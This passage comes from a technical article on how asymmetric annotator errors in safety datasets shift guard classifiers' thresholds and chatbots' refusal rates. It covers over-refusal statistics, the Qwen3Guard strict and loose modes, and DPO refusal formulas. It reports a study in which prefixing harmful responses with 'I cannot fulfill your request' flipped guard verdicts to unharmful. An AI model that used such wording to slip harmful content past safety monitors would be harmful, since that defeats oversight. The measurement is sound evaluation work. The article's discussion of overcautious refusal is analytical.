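| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 1.7 | +0.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.7% | 24.9% | 2.3 | +0.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 1.2 | +0.7 |

Gemma and GPT-4.1 mini have similar accuracy (83% and 85%) and similar sensitivity, but they tend to err in opposite directions. A developer who chose between them on accuracy alone would unknowingly choose the direction of the label noise. Llama's d′ is so low that it barely distinguishes harmful from benign items, so adjusting its criterion would only exchange false alarms for misses. A version of the same model trained to reason step by step had error rates of 16.5% and 20.8%, which correspond to a d′ of about 1.8.

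These averages combine benchmarks with different policies, so the last two columns are only approximate. The models are also small and much less capable than current frontier models. To check the benchmark labels, Hu had two stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, relabel 150 of the items. Their chance-corrected agreement with the original labels was 0.89 and 0.87, or roughly 94% raw agreement on balanced data, which makes large one-sided errors in those labels less likely.

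The direction of error can also change with the task. Kotte tested three 7-billion-parameter models on tweets. One of them, Mistral, wrongly flagged 60.4% of benign tweets as hate speech and missed only 5.1% of hateful ones. When it labelled tweets as offensive or not, it wrongly flagged 16.5% of the inoffensive tweets and missed 31.2% of the offensive ones. Kotte's description of Mistral as a model that overcorrects therefore fits only the hate-speech task. Under signal detection formulas, Mistral's sensitivity was about the same in both tasks (1.4 and 1.5), but its criterion differed by 1.2 units. Qwen's errors reversed in the same way.

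Comparing the overall share of "harmful" labels with the true share can miss these errors. A third model, Zephyr, labelled 43.0% of the tweets as hate speech, the same share as in the reference labels. But it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and flagged 23.9% of the others. The shares matched because there happened to be as many misses as false alarms.

### Zhu and colleagues' audit of 11 datasets

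The most extensive estimates of error in the original labels of well-known safety datasets come from Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*. They audited four conversation datasets and seven kinds of label in Civil Comments, a collection of about two million online comments. Their method estimates the transition matrix from how often similar texts have different labels, without using reference labels. It then flags individual labels that disagree with those of similar texts.

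| Dataset or label | Estimated ρ_b | Estimated ρ_h | Labels flagged as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 15.4% | 11.1% | 6.96% |
| SafeRLHF | 12.5% | 10.7% | 4.46% |
| Anthropic Red-Team | 17.4% | 18.7% | 12.36% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 49.8% | 50.2% | 15.11% |
| Civil Comments: toxicity | 29.7% | 22.7% | 4.82% |
| Civil Comments: severe toxicity | 26.5% | 35.7% | 5.40% |
| Civil Comments: obscene | 36.9% | 27.4% | 2.22% |
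| Civil Comments: sexually explicit | 34.1% | 12.7% | 2.35% |
| Civil Comments: identity attack | 27.1% | 17.9% | 5.74% |
| Civil Comments: insult | 30.4% | 22.0% | 4.39% |
| Civil Comments: threat | 32.9% | 18.4% | 3.95% |

At face value, false alarms are more frequent than misses in eight of the 11 rows. In one false alarm, from BeaverTails, a user asks how to hack Amazon to get free books and the assistant replies that this can't be done legally, yet the label is "unsafe". An annotator who judged the question instead of the exchange would make this mistake. Liu (2023), in *The Importance of Human-Labeled Data in the Era of LLMs*, points out a miss in the Red-Team data, where an annotator rated a transcript with instructions for a Molotov cocktail "rarely harmful". Zhu and colleagues count that rating as harmless.

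Some of the noise arose when Zhu and colleagues split each pair of conversations in Anthropic's Harmless dataset and turned its relative label into two absolute ones, harmless and harmful. The two error rates add up to 100%, so the split labels carry no information about harm in the absolute sense. Zhu and colleagues attribute most of this to the splitting. The two conversations usually differ only in the last response, so the text most similar to each one is probably the other, which was given the opposite label.

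They also split the multi-turn Red-Team conversations into single exchanges and gave each one the label of the whole conversation. In one exchange marked harmful, a user asks for help with a plan and the assistant asks what kind of help. The full conversation may well have been harmful, in which case the original annotator made no mistake.

### Testing the audit

The error rates estimated for BeaverTails (a ρ_b of 15.4% and a ρ_h of 11.1%) imply that about 13% of all labels are wrong, given that annotators marked about 55% of the items unsafe, but the method flagged only 6.96%. Zhu and colleagues argue that their flagging is conservative, which would mean that it misses about half of the errors. The estimated rates may instead be too high. Two annotators who had those rates and erred independently would agree about 77% of the time, whereas Ji and colleagues report 81.68%, so the estimates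 can be right only if annotators tend to make the same mistakes.

A more serious problem is that the transition matrix estimated for Civil Comments can't describe the dataset as a whole. If annotators called 29.7% of the benign comments toxic, and an even larger share of the toxic ones, then at least 29.7% of all comments would be labelled toxic. The actual share is 14%, even with the low bar Zhu and colleagues used, which counted a comment as toxic if 30% of its annotators called it toxic. The other six Civil Comments rows have the same problem, because harmless comments outnumber harmful ones by about ten to one.

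Zhu and colleagues also had in-house reviewers recheck 1,000 comments that the method had flagged for toxicity errors and 1,000 random comments that it had not. The results for the flagged comments were:

| Proposed change | Proposals | Upheld by reviewers | Share upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| From non-toxic to toxic | 903 | 342 | 38% |
| From toxic to non-toxic | 97 | 73 | 75% |

The proposed changes alone suggest that missed toxicity outnumbers false alarms by more than nine to one, but the ratio is under five to one among the changes reviewers upheld. A developer who accepted every proposal would correct 342 misses but create 561 new false alarms by the reviewers' standard, so the cleaning would make the noise asymmetric.

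The reviewers disputed 189 labels in the unflagged sample as well. Zhu and colleagues calculate that the method detected 415 of the 604 errors, or 68.71%. That rate is too high for the full dataset, because flagged comments make up half of the two samples but only 4.82% of the dataset. If each sample is weighted by its group's share of the dataset, the reviewers would dispute about 20% of all labels, and the method would have found a tenth of those.

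With the same weighting, the miss rate (ρ_h) is higher than the false-alarm rate (ρ_b) by the reviewers' standard, however the 189 disputed labels divide between the two errors. Zhu and colleagues do not report that division. If all 189 were missed toxicity, ρ_h would be about 59% and ρ_b about 0.5%. If as many as possible were false alarms, ρ_h would be about 98% and ρ_b about 15%. The estimated transition matrix has the opposite order, with ρ_b higher than ρ_h.

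These figures don't prove that the original annotators were lenient, because the reviewers may have had a more cautious criterion. Even if everyone is equally skilled, reviewers who are stricter than the annotators will find mostly misses, and more lenient reviewers will find mostly false alarms. An audit can therefore establish the direction of the errors only if its reviewers apply the criterion that the policy requires.

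The finding that false alarms are more common in BeaverTails is therefore tentative. The gap between 15.4% false alarms and 11.1% misses corresponds to a criterion only a tenth of a unit on the cautious side of neutral. The gap is smaller in SafeRLHF, and in Red-Team misses are more common. The CourtGuard audit also provides no evidence of a general bias in either direction, since its corrections barely changed the number of "unsafe" labels.

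To find out which way annotators err more often in a particular dataset, a developer should have reviewers recheck random samples of both the "harmful" and the "benign" labels, including labels that no algorithm has flagged. The developer can then use Bayes' rule to convert the share of wrong labels in each sample into ρ_b and ρ_h. The "benign" sample usually needs to be larger. If 10% of items are truly harmful, a miss rate of 20% makes only about 2% of the "benign" labels wrong, so a sample of 100 would contain about two misses.

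## How unequal error rates shift a harm classifier

Suppose annotators label 20% of benign prompts harmful, and a developer trains a guard classifier on their labels. If the noise is class-conditional and the guard has plenty of training data, it will still flag almost none of the clearly benign prompts. The errors change how probable harm has to be before the guard flags a prompt, which affects only borderline cases.

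### The shifted threshold

An item with content x can get the label "harmful" in two ways. It may be truly harmful, with probability η, and the annotator doesn't miss it. Or it may be truly benign, with probability 1 − η, and the annotator raises a false alarm. Write η̃ for the total probability that the item is labelled harmful. Then:

η̃ = (1 − ρ_h)η + ρ_b(1 − η) = ρ_b + (1 − ρ_b − ρ_h)η

*Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) derives the same formula. The formula is a straight line that rises from ρ_b for items that are certainly benign to 1 − ρ_h for items that are certainly harmful.

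A guard trained on these labels learns η̃ instead of η, because the noisy labels are all it has to learn from. It normally flags an item when its estimate exceeds one half. Substituting the formula for η̃ gives the condition in terms of the true harm probability:

ρ_b + (1 − ρ_b − ρ_h)η > 1/2, which means η > (1/2 − ρ_b)/(1 − ρ_b − ρ_h).

The last step divides by 1 − ρ_b − ρ_h, which is positive when ρ_b + ρ_h < 1. In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues prove this result and conclude that the best classifiers for noisy and clean labels differ only in the threshold they apply to η.

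With ρ_b = 0.20 and ρ_h = 0.05, the threshold is 0.30/0.75 = 0.40. Suppose the question about getting into a locked phone has an η of 0.45. Annotators label it harmful with probability 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.45, or about 0.54, so the guard flags it. A provider that blocks flagged prompts then refuses everyone who asks, although the policy allows the request in 55% of cases.

With ρ_b = 0.05 and ρ_h = 0.25, the threshold is 0.45/0.70, or about 0.64. A prompt with η = 0.60 gets a score of 0.47 and passes, although it is harmful more often than not. When the two rates are equal, the denominator is twice the numerator, so the threshold stays at 0.50 even if annotators mislabel 30% of each class.

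The size of the shift depends on the total noise as well as on the gap between the rates:

threshold − 1/2 = (ρ_h − ρ_b)/(2(1 − ρ_b − ρ_h)).

Rates of 0.40 and 0.25 have the same gap as 0.20 and 0.05, but they push the threshold down to 0.29 instead of 0.40.

A shifted threshold also implies a judgement about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. A developer with perfect labels would choose a threshold of 0.40 if a miss were 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. In general, the noisy labels make the guard behave as if a miss were (1/2 − ρ_h)/(1/2 − ρ_b) times as bad as a false alarm, whether or not the developer intended that weighting.

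This can matter a great deal when language models do the labelling. The table applies the formula to the error rates Hu measured for six models, assuming their errors are class-conditional.

| Model that labels the data | ρ_b | ρ_h | The guard flags an item when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | always |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | η > 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | η > 0.35 |
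| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | η > 0.59 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.7% | 24.9% | η > 0.64 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | never |

Gemma and GPT-4.1 mini are about equally accurate, but guards trained on their labels would treat every prompt with η between 0.35 and 0.64 differently. In the first and last rows, one error rate exceeds one half, so most labels in that class are wrong and the guard flags everything or nothing. The rates that Zhu and colleagues estimated for BeaverTails (15.4% and 11.1%) would move the threshold only from 0.50 to 0.47.

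### Why a new threshold can repair the shift

The Python question has an η close to 0. With ρ_b = 0.20 and ρ_h = 0.05, its score is about 0.20, well below one half, so the guard lets it through even though annotators mislabelled a fifth of such questions. The noise changes the guard's decision only for prompts between the old threshold and the new one. If 200 of 10,000 prompts have an η between 0.40 and 0.50, with an average of 0.45, the guard now flags those 200 as well, of which about 110 are benign and 90 harmful. The annotators' 20% false-alarm rate therefore adds false alarms on only about 1% of all prompts.

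The noise also leaves the order of the prompts unchanged. Because η̃ rises whenever η rises, a prompt that is more likely to be harmful still gets a higher score. AUC, the usual measure of ranking, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. It depends only on the order of the scores, so the ideal classifiers for noisy and clean labels have the same AUC. *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) draws the same conclusion. A guard that over-refuses but has an excellent AUC on carefully adjudicated test items may therefore only need a different threshold, whereas a poor AUC points to some other problem.

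A developer who knows the two rates can calculate the new threshold. An item with η = 0.50 has a score of (1 + ρ_b − ρ_h)/2, so the guard should flag scores above 0.575 in the first example and above 0.40 in the second. Weighting the training loss can do the same. If the rates are unknown, the developer can choose the threshold by experiment. *FlexGuard* (2026), a guard that scores risk from 0 to 100, includes a procedure that tries every threshold on a small set of items labelled under the desired policy and keeps the one that performs best. Those labels need to be less noisy than the training labels, because tuning for accuracy on equally noisy labels would lead back to the shifted threshold.

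Equal error rates are harmless only if the developer wants a threshold of one half. Suppose a cautious provider wants to flag every prompt with an η above 0.20, and both error rates are 10%. The provider needs a score threshold of 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.26. If it uses 0.20 instead, the guard flags every prompt with an η above 0.125. If ρ_b were 0.20, a score threshold of 0.20 would flag practically every prompt.

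Some guards also produce scores that leave little room for adjustment. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and found that 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one. When the false-alarm rate was held at 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful items. A guard trained to output only a label had much more informative scores, which differed from its actual accuracy by 4.3 percentage points on average.

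*OpenGuardrails* (2025) applies an adjustable threshold to the probability that the guard's first word is "unsafe", much as Llama Guard does. The paper claims that Qwen3Guard, a family of guards from Alibaba, can't be tuned continuously because it gives its verdict as text. This seems too strong, since anyone who runs the published model can read off the probabilities of the words in its verdict, though these may not be spread out enough to be useful.

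### Limited data, memorised errors and simple models

The threshold formula assumes that the guard can average over many labels on similar content. A crude guard that copies the label of the most similar training prompt reproduces the annotators' error rate, so with ρ_b = 0.20 it flags 20% of clearly benign prompts. If it instead takes a majority vote of the three most similar prompts, and their label errors are independent, the figure falls to 10.4%. With 15 prompts it is 0.4%. The formula describes the limit as the number of similar prompts grows, and a guard trained on only a few examples of each kind of request may be far from that limit.

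Noise also makes differences between prompts harder to detect. When ρ_b + ρ_h = 0.25, a difference of 0.10 in η shrinks to 0.075 in η̃, and a developer needs roughly 1.8 times as many labels to measure it equally well. When the rates add up to 0.80, the developer needs 25 times as many labels.

An experiment on a related task gives some idea of how much label errors reduce accuracy. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, fine-tuned a text model to choose among named options, such as which department should handle a customer's message. With 2,818 training examples, it was right 86.9% of the time. When they replaced 20% of the labels with other options at random, accuracy fell by 3.4 percentage points, although an ideal classifier with unlimited data would have lost nothing. The loss was 7.4 points when each wrong label was instead the option most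 easily confused with the right one, because consistent errors reinforce each other, while random errors partly cancel out.

These results come from single runs on synthetic data, and none of the tasks involved safety labelling. Khan and Misri also didn't test wrong labels that always pointed to one arbitrary option, so part of the extra damage may have come from the options being easy to confuse.

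Large models can also memorise individual errors. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained language models on arithmetic problems, some of which had wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. The models first learned to add, and by step 4,000 they gave the correct answer to nearly all the mislabelled training problems, even though they had never seen those answers. Later they memorised the wrong ones. A guard that memorised errors in this way might flag a mislabelled version of the Python question while handling other versions correctly, so its false alarms would no longer be confined to borderline prompts.

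How much a model memorises depends on how it is trained. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites a comparison in which methods that adjust only a small number of parameters were generally more robust than full fine-tuning to noise rates of 20–60%. The suggested reason is that they have less capacity to memorise.

Too little capacity can also be a problem. Some low-compute classifiers only add up weighted features of a text, and even symmetric noise can make them fail badly. Long and Servedio proved this in 2010 for convex potential functions, a family of losses that includes the logistic loss. For any noise rate between zero and one half, there is a dataset on which minimising such a loss gives a classifier no better than guessing, although some weighted sum would classify the clean data perfectly. *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) restates the theorem.

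*A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) describes a simple version of the example. Each item has 21 features that vote for one class or the other, and the majority is always right. Some votes are unanimous, while others are 11 to 10. Random noise then flips a few labels. When it flips the label of a unanimous item, the majority rule appears wrong by the largest possible margin, and a convex loss penalises such mistakes heavily. Training changes the weights to reduce this penalty, and items with narrow majorities are misclassified as a result. More data doesn't help, because the classifier already performs badly on its own training set.

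The theorem concerns weighted sums of fixed features, which later papers often fail to mention when they cite it. *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022) collects examples, including the statement that "any convex potential loss is not robust to uniform or symmetric label noise". Taken literally, this would mean that the losses used to train most guards are not robust to symmetric noise, whatever the model. But as Patrini and colleagues point out, symmetric noise leaves the ideal classifier unchanged, so a sufficiently flexible model can find it given enough data. A fine-tuned language model is much closer to having that flexibility than a weighted sum is. The theorem is more relevant to lightweight guards that fit a linear classifier to another model's internal representations, and even for those it describes a worst case.

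### When the errors depend on content

The classifier still gets the Python question right under class-conditional noise because most questions like it are labelled correctly. That may not be true if the word "kill" itself causes annotators to mislabel them.

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) shows that when noise depends on content, the formula for η̃ still holds for each item, using that item's own error rates, ρ_b(x) and ρ_h(x). Each kind of content therefore has its own threshold. For a clearly benign prompt, η̃ equals ρ_b(x), so the guard flags the prompt if annotators mislabel more than half of the prompts like it.

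Suppose 5% of benign prompts contain violent words. Annotators label 60% of these harmful, but only 1% of the other benign prompts, so the overall ρ_b is about 4%. If ρ_h is also 4%, the threshold formula predicts no shift. Yet the ideal guard flags every benign prompt with a violent word, because "harmful" is the majority label for that group. It therefore wrongly flags 5% of benign prompts, compared with the annotators' 4%. If annotators had mislabelled 40% of the group instead of 60%, the guard would have flagged none of it.

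*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) calls noise "class-preserving" when the correct label is still the most likely one for every item. In its example of a failure, annotators label wolves as dogs more often than as wolves. A model trained on those labels learns to label wolves as dogs, and more data of the same kind makes it more confident in the error.

Moving the guard's threshold doesn't solve this problem either. Suppose annotators also miss 45% of politely worded fraud requests. These requests are clearly harmful but score 0.55, while the benign prompts with violent words score 0.60. Any threshold low enough to catch the fraud therefore blocks the Python question too. The noise has ranked these harmful requests below the benign prompts, so the AUC also falls.

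Some content-dependent noise is less damaging. Menon and colleagues prove that the threshold of one half remains correct if each item's false-alarm and miss rates are equal and below one half. The ranking of items within a class can still change. Suppose one prompt has an η of 0.9 and error rates of 40%, and another has an η of 0.7 and no errors. Their scores are 0.58 and 0.70, so the guard correctly flags both but ranks them in the wrong order.

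The order is preserved under a different condition, roughly that errors become more common as η approaches one half. Menon and colleagues consider this a reasonable model of human annotators, who make more mistakes on harder items. The model fits the locked-phone question well but not the Python question, which careful adjudicators would find easy.

Some evidence suggests that errors in real safety labels vary with content. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) had people relabel prompts from WildGuardMix, a large dataset for training guard models. They changed "safe" to "harmful" at a rate of 18.7% among adversarial prompts, which often disguise a harmful request in innocent language, and 7.0% among other prompts. These are disagreement rates, not miss rates, because the new annotators can also be wrong and the adversarial group may simply contain more harmful prompts. But the difference is in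 the direction we would expect if polite or fictional framing hides harm from whoever labels the data.

Guards often react to individual words. *GLiGuard* reports errors on harmless prompts containing "charge", "punish" and "burn it down". *Shortcut Learning in Safety* (2025) finds that current guards often rely too heavily on keywords that happen to correlate with their training labels, and become much less accurate when the keywords change. Like over-refusal, this behaviour doesn't prove that the labels were wrong.

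### Qwen3Guard's strict and loose models

A developer can also move the threshold deliberately, without changing any labels. Alibaba's Qwen team did this to find borderline items, as described in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). The team split its training data in half. On each half it trained one strict and one loose model by changing the mix of safe and unsafe examples, then used both to label the other half. It labelled an item "controversial" if the two models disagreed.

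The team contradicts itself about which training mix produced which model. It first writes that doubling the share of safe examples made the model more permissive than using equal numbers of safe and unsafe ones. It then writes that it trained the strict model on extra safe examples and the permissive model on extra unsafe ones.

The arithmetic supports the first account. In a balanced dataset, suppose a fraction η of the items with certain content are unsafe. If the developer duplicates every safe example, the training data contain 2(1 − η) safe examples for every η unsafe ones. The model flags the content only if η > 2(1 − η), or η > 2/3. Doubling the unsafe examples instead lowers the threshold to 1/3. Extra safe examples should therefore produce the loose model, and the two recipes are probably swapped in the second account.

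Doubling the number of safe examples moves the threshold to 2/3, as does mislabelling a quarter of the harmful items and none of the safe ones (ρ_h = 0.25, ρ_b = 0). A guard's leniency is therefore not enough to show that annotators missed harm, since the mix of training data can cause it even when every label is correct.

If each model doubled a different class (the team tuned the actual ratios on a validation set), the two would disagree about items with an η between 1/3 and 2/3. Unequal error rates are most likely to push these items across the threshold, so it makes sense to give them a separate label. But the models estimate η from noisy labels. If annotators marked 60% of benign "kill" prompts harmful, those prompts would also fall between the two thresholds and be labelled controversial, even though they are clearly benign.

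At run time, a provider can treat "controversial" as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). The table shows how this choice affects the 4-billion-parameter model's F1, a score from 0 to 100 that falls with both misses and false alarms.

| Set of test prompts | Trained without "controversial" | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
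| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |

Loose mode is about 15 points better on ToxicChat and about 16 points worse on Aegis. The Qwen team attributes this to Aegis's stricter labelling policy. If so, no single threshold suits all three test sets, and a guard can look overcautious on one and lax on another even if its training labels contain no errors. The team's headline averages use whichever mode scored better on each test. They therefore overstate the guard's performance, because a provider has to choose a mode before seeing the correct labels.

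### Refusal wording as a shortcut

Guards that check responses can fail in a way that the two error rates don't capture. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports that WildGuardMix contains 21,286 responses to harmful prompts, and that all 10,651 refusals among them were labelled unharmful. In GR-Train, another dataset for training guards, only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labelled harmful. Developers often build such datasets by collecting safe responses from models trained to refuse and harmful responses from models without that training, so refusal wording and harmful content rarely appear together.

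A guard trained on this data could learn to assess what a response contains, or to treat "I cannot fulfill your request" as a sign that the response is safe. Both rules work on nearly all the training examples. To test which rule guards had learned, Feng and colleagues added a refusal sentence to the start of harmful responses and left the harmful content unchanged. They tried three refusal sentences and counted how often at least one of them changed a guard's verdict from harmful to unharmful. As a control, they did the same with three other sentences, such as "The capital of France is Paris."

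The table gives the results for 282 harmful responses from WildGuardTest, the test portion of WildGuardMix.

| Guard | Training data | Verdicts changed by a refusal | Verdicts changed by a control |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
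| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | derived from Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The percentages are shares of all 282 responses, including those a guard had originally missed. WildGuard originally caught 67.4% of the 282, so a refusal sentence reversed more than half of its correct verdicts. The effect grew as the refusal became more complete. Adding "I cannot" changed 4.6% of WildGuard's verdicts and adding "I cannot fulfill your request" changed 21.4%, while "fulfill your request" on its own changed none.

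The guards often labelled an altered response unharmful while still classifying it as complying with the request, so confusion with refusals does not explain all of the changed harm verdicts. Five of the guards in the study also report whether a response is a refusal. When a refusal sentence changed the harm verdict of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, it also changed the refusal verdict only 18.6% of the time. For GuardReasoner-1B the figure was 65.5%.

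None of this requires a wrong label. A plain refusal to explain how to make a bomb is unharmful, and all 10,651 labels may be correct. Both error rates would then be zero, the transition matrix would have nothing to correct, and the threshold would stay at one half. But the data contain no examples of a response that refuses and then helps anyway, so the labels don't determine how the guard should treat one. Training determines the guard's estimate of η only for the kinds of content in the data.

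A difference in Aegis2 may explain the last two rows of the table. Its developers added 5,200 synthetic safe responses, many of which explain a danger or suggest an alternative instead of refusing outright, so safe responses are less closely tied to refusal wording. But the guards in the table also differ in their underlying models and training methods, so the comparison is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. A direct test would be to train the same guard twice, once with harmful responses that contain refusals and once without them.

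*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) looks for the opposite error in models trained to resist malicious instructions. It adds words associated with attacks to 113 harmless prompts and measures how often the models reject them. A guard that flags the Python question may have similarly learned to treat "kill" as a sign of harm. A developer can investigate by rechecking the training labels of benign prompts that contain the word. If most of the labels are wrong, the prompts need relabelling. If the labels are right but such prompts are rare, the guard needs more harmless examples containing the word. The Qwen team did this for "make" by pairing "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake".

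## How errors in preference labels reach a model's refusals

A guard classifier trained on labels with class-conditional noise still lets the Python question through, because its decision depends only on whether the score is above one half. A chatbot trained on preference pairs has no such cut-off, and how often it refuses depends on how strongly the labels favour refusing. A minority of wrong labels can therefore change its behaviour even on a clear-cut prompt.

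### From preferences to a refusal rate

Take a prompt with two possible responses, a refusal R and a compliant answer A. Let p now stand for the probability that the refusal is truly preferred, instead of the share of harmful items. The Bradley–Terry model sets p = σ(r(R) − r(A)), so the difference between the two rewards, called the margin, is

r(R) − r(A) = ln[p/(1 − p)].

In the formula that Rafailov and colleagues use for the optimal chatbot, dividing the refusal's probability by the compliant answer's removes the normalising factor Z:

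π(R)/π(A) = [π_ref(R)/π_ref(A)] · [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β).

The odds of refusing after training therefore equal the odds before training multiplied by the preference odds raised to the power 1/β. The same formula applies to RLHF with a separate reward model, because it has the same optimum.

Annotators can err in two directions here too. Let ρ_b be the rate at which they choose the refusal when the compliant answer is truly better, and ρ_h the rate at which they choose the compliant answer when the refusal is truly better. The observed preference for refusal is then

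p̃ = ρ_b + (1 − ρ_b − ρ_h)p,

which has the same form as the formula for η̃. With ρ_b = 0.20 and ρ_h = 0.05, it becomes 0.20 + 0.75p.

Suppose the reference model refuses 10% of the time and β = 1. On a benign prompt with p = 0.02, correct labels give refusal odds of (0.10/0.90) × (0.02/0.98). This is a refusal rate of 0.2%. The noisy labels raise the observed preference for refusal to 0.215 and the refusal rate to about 3%. On a harmful prompt with p = 0.98, correct labels give a refusal rate of 84%. The noisy labels lower the observed preference for refusal to 0.935 and the refusal rate to about 62%.

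So the chatbot refuses more benign requests and complies with more harmful ones, even though the annotators wrongly favour refusal four times as often as they wrongly favour compliance. The table compares this case with other error rates.

| Errors favouring refusal (ρ_b) | Errors favouring compliance (ρ_h) | Refusals, benign prompt | Refusals, harmful prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 84% |
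| 20% | 5% | 3.0% | 62% |
| 20% | 0% | 3.0% | 87% |
| 12.5% | 12.5% | 1.8% | 41% |
| 5% | 20% | 0.8% | 29% |

In the third row, all the damage on the harmful prompt comes from errors favouring compliance, which have the smaller error rate. Out of 1,000 correct labels on that prompt, 980 favour refusal and 20 favour compliance, a ratio of 49 to 1. The noise changes the counts to 935 and 65, about 14 to 1. This shift of 45 labels more than triples the number favouring compliance.

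Noise lowers refusals on a given prompt when p is above ρ_b/(ρ_b + ρ_h), which is 0.80 here, and raises them when p is below that. A developer who knows only that the annotators lean towards refusal can therefore predict more refusals on benign prompts, but not on clearly harmful ones.

### Why the margin shrinks

The errors bring the two rewards closer together. On the benign prompt the margin falls from 3.9 points for compliance to 1.3, and on the harmful prompt it falls from 3.9 points for refusal to 2.7. The errors also cap the margin. Even if the refusal is never the better response (p = 0), annotators choose it 20% of the time, so compliance can lead by at most 1.4 points, while refusal can lead by at most 2.9. With β = 1 and a reference model that refuses 10% of the time, the refusal rate therefore stays between 2.7% and 68%, however obvious the right response is.

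The DPO loss produces this result by giving more weight to pairs whose labels contradict the model's current ranking. Suppose the chatbot has already learned the correct 3.9-point margin on the benign prompt. A pair labelled in favour of compliance then gets a weight of 0.02, while a pair labelled in favour of refusal gets 0.98. Although 785 of every 1,000 labels favour compliance, the 215 that favour refusal now have about 13 times as much total weight. The margin shrinks until the two totals are equal, at 1.3 points. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), who propose a more noise-tolerant way to train on preferences in *ROPO*, warn that this weighting may amplify the effect of wrong labels.

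They also prove that noise with equal error rates moves the learned preference towards one half, by an amount proportional to both the error rate and the distance of the true preference from one half. The learned preference therefore moves most on clear-cut prompts. By contrast, noise affects a guard classifier's decisions only on borderline items.

### Temperature and the reference model

The penalty strength β determines how much these changes in margin affect the refusal rate. It is also called the temperature, but it is separate from the temperature used when sampling text. The table keeps the reference model's refusal rate at 10% and the error rates at 20% and 5%. Each entry gives the refusal rate with correct labels, then with noisy ones. The borderline prompt has p = 0.45, the value the locked-phone question would have if refusing were the better response whenever the request is harmful.

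| β | Benign (p = 0.02) | Borderline (p = 0.45) | Harmful (p = 0.98) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6% → 5.5% | 9% → 11% | 44% → 30% |
| 1 | 0.2% → 3.0% | 8% → 11% | 84% → 62% |
| 0.5 | 0.005% → 0.8% | 7% → 13% | 99.6% → 96% |
| 0.1 | about 0% → about 0% | 1.5% → 33% | about 100% → about 100% |

At a low temperature, the chatbot behaves much like a guard classifier. It handles clear cases correctly despite the noise, and the errors affect prompts near a threshold. With β = 0.1, it refuses half the time at p = 0.55 if the labels are correct and at p = 0.47 if they are noisy. As β approaches zero, these values approach the guard's thresholds of 0.50 and 0.40.

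The formula describes a chatbot that has fitted the preferences perfectly, so the β values that Rafailov and colleagues use (0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation) don't establish that clear-cut prompts are safe in practice. With correct labels and β = 0.1, a perfect fit would require the odds of refusing the harmful prompt to grow by a factor of 49^10, or about 80 quadrillion, which a short training run is unlikely to achieve. If training stops early, the chatbot's refusal rates stay closer to those of the reference model, and the bottom row of the table is a poor guide to them.

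The reference model matters because training multiplies its odds instead of replacing them. With β = 1, the same errors have these effects:

| Reference model refuses | Benign (p = 0.02) | Harmful (p = 0.98) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 0.02% → 0.3% | 33% → 13% |
| 10% | 0.2% → 3.0% | 84% → 62% |
| 50% | 2% → 21.5% | 98% → 93.5% |
| 90% | 16% → 71% | 99.8% → 99.2% |

Noise does the most damage when the reference model already tends to respond in the wrong way. If that model refuses the Python question 90% of the time, correct labels reduce this to 16%, while noisy ones leave it at 71%. If it almost never refuses, over-refusal is negligible and the main problem is compliance with harmful requests. Real models refuse some prompts much more often than others, so a developer would need to apply the formula with each prompt's starting refusal rate.

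The calculation also treats all refusals as one response and all compliant answers as another, although a polite refusal and a curt one can have different rewards. The formula still gives the ratio between the probabilities of any two responses, but calculating the total refusal rate would require adding up the probabilities of many refusals.

### The claim that asymmetry disappears

Some researchers who study noisy preferences conclude that developers can ignore the difference between the two error rates. Liang and colleagues state in one sentence that symmetric and asymmetric noise are equivalent for preference data, because swapping the two responses reverses the correct label. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) formalise this claim in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* and use it to justify SymPO, a noise-tolerant training method.

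Their error rates depend on the order of the responses. Let y = +1 if the first response is truly better and y = −1 if the second is. Annotators wrongly choose the second response at rate ε_p and wrongly choose the first at rate ε_n. The first response is truly better in a share π_p of the pairs. The lemma says that, for any model that scores a pair by subtracting one reward from the other, the expected loss is the same as under symmetric noise with the rate

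π_p ε_p + (1 − π_p) ε_n.

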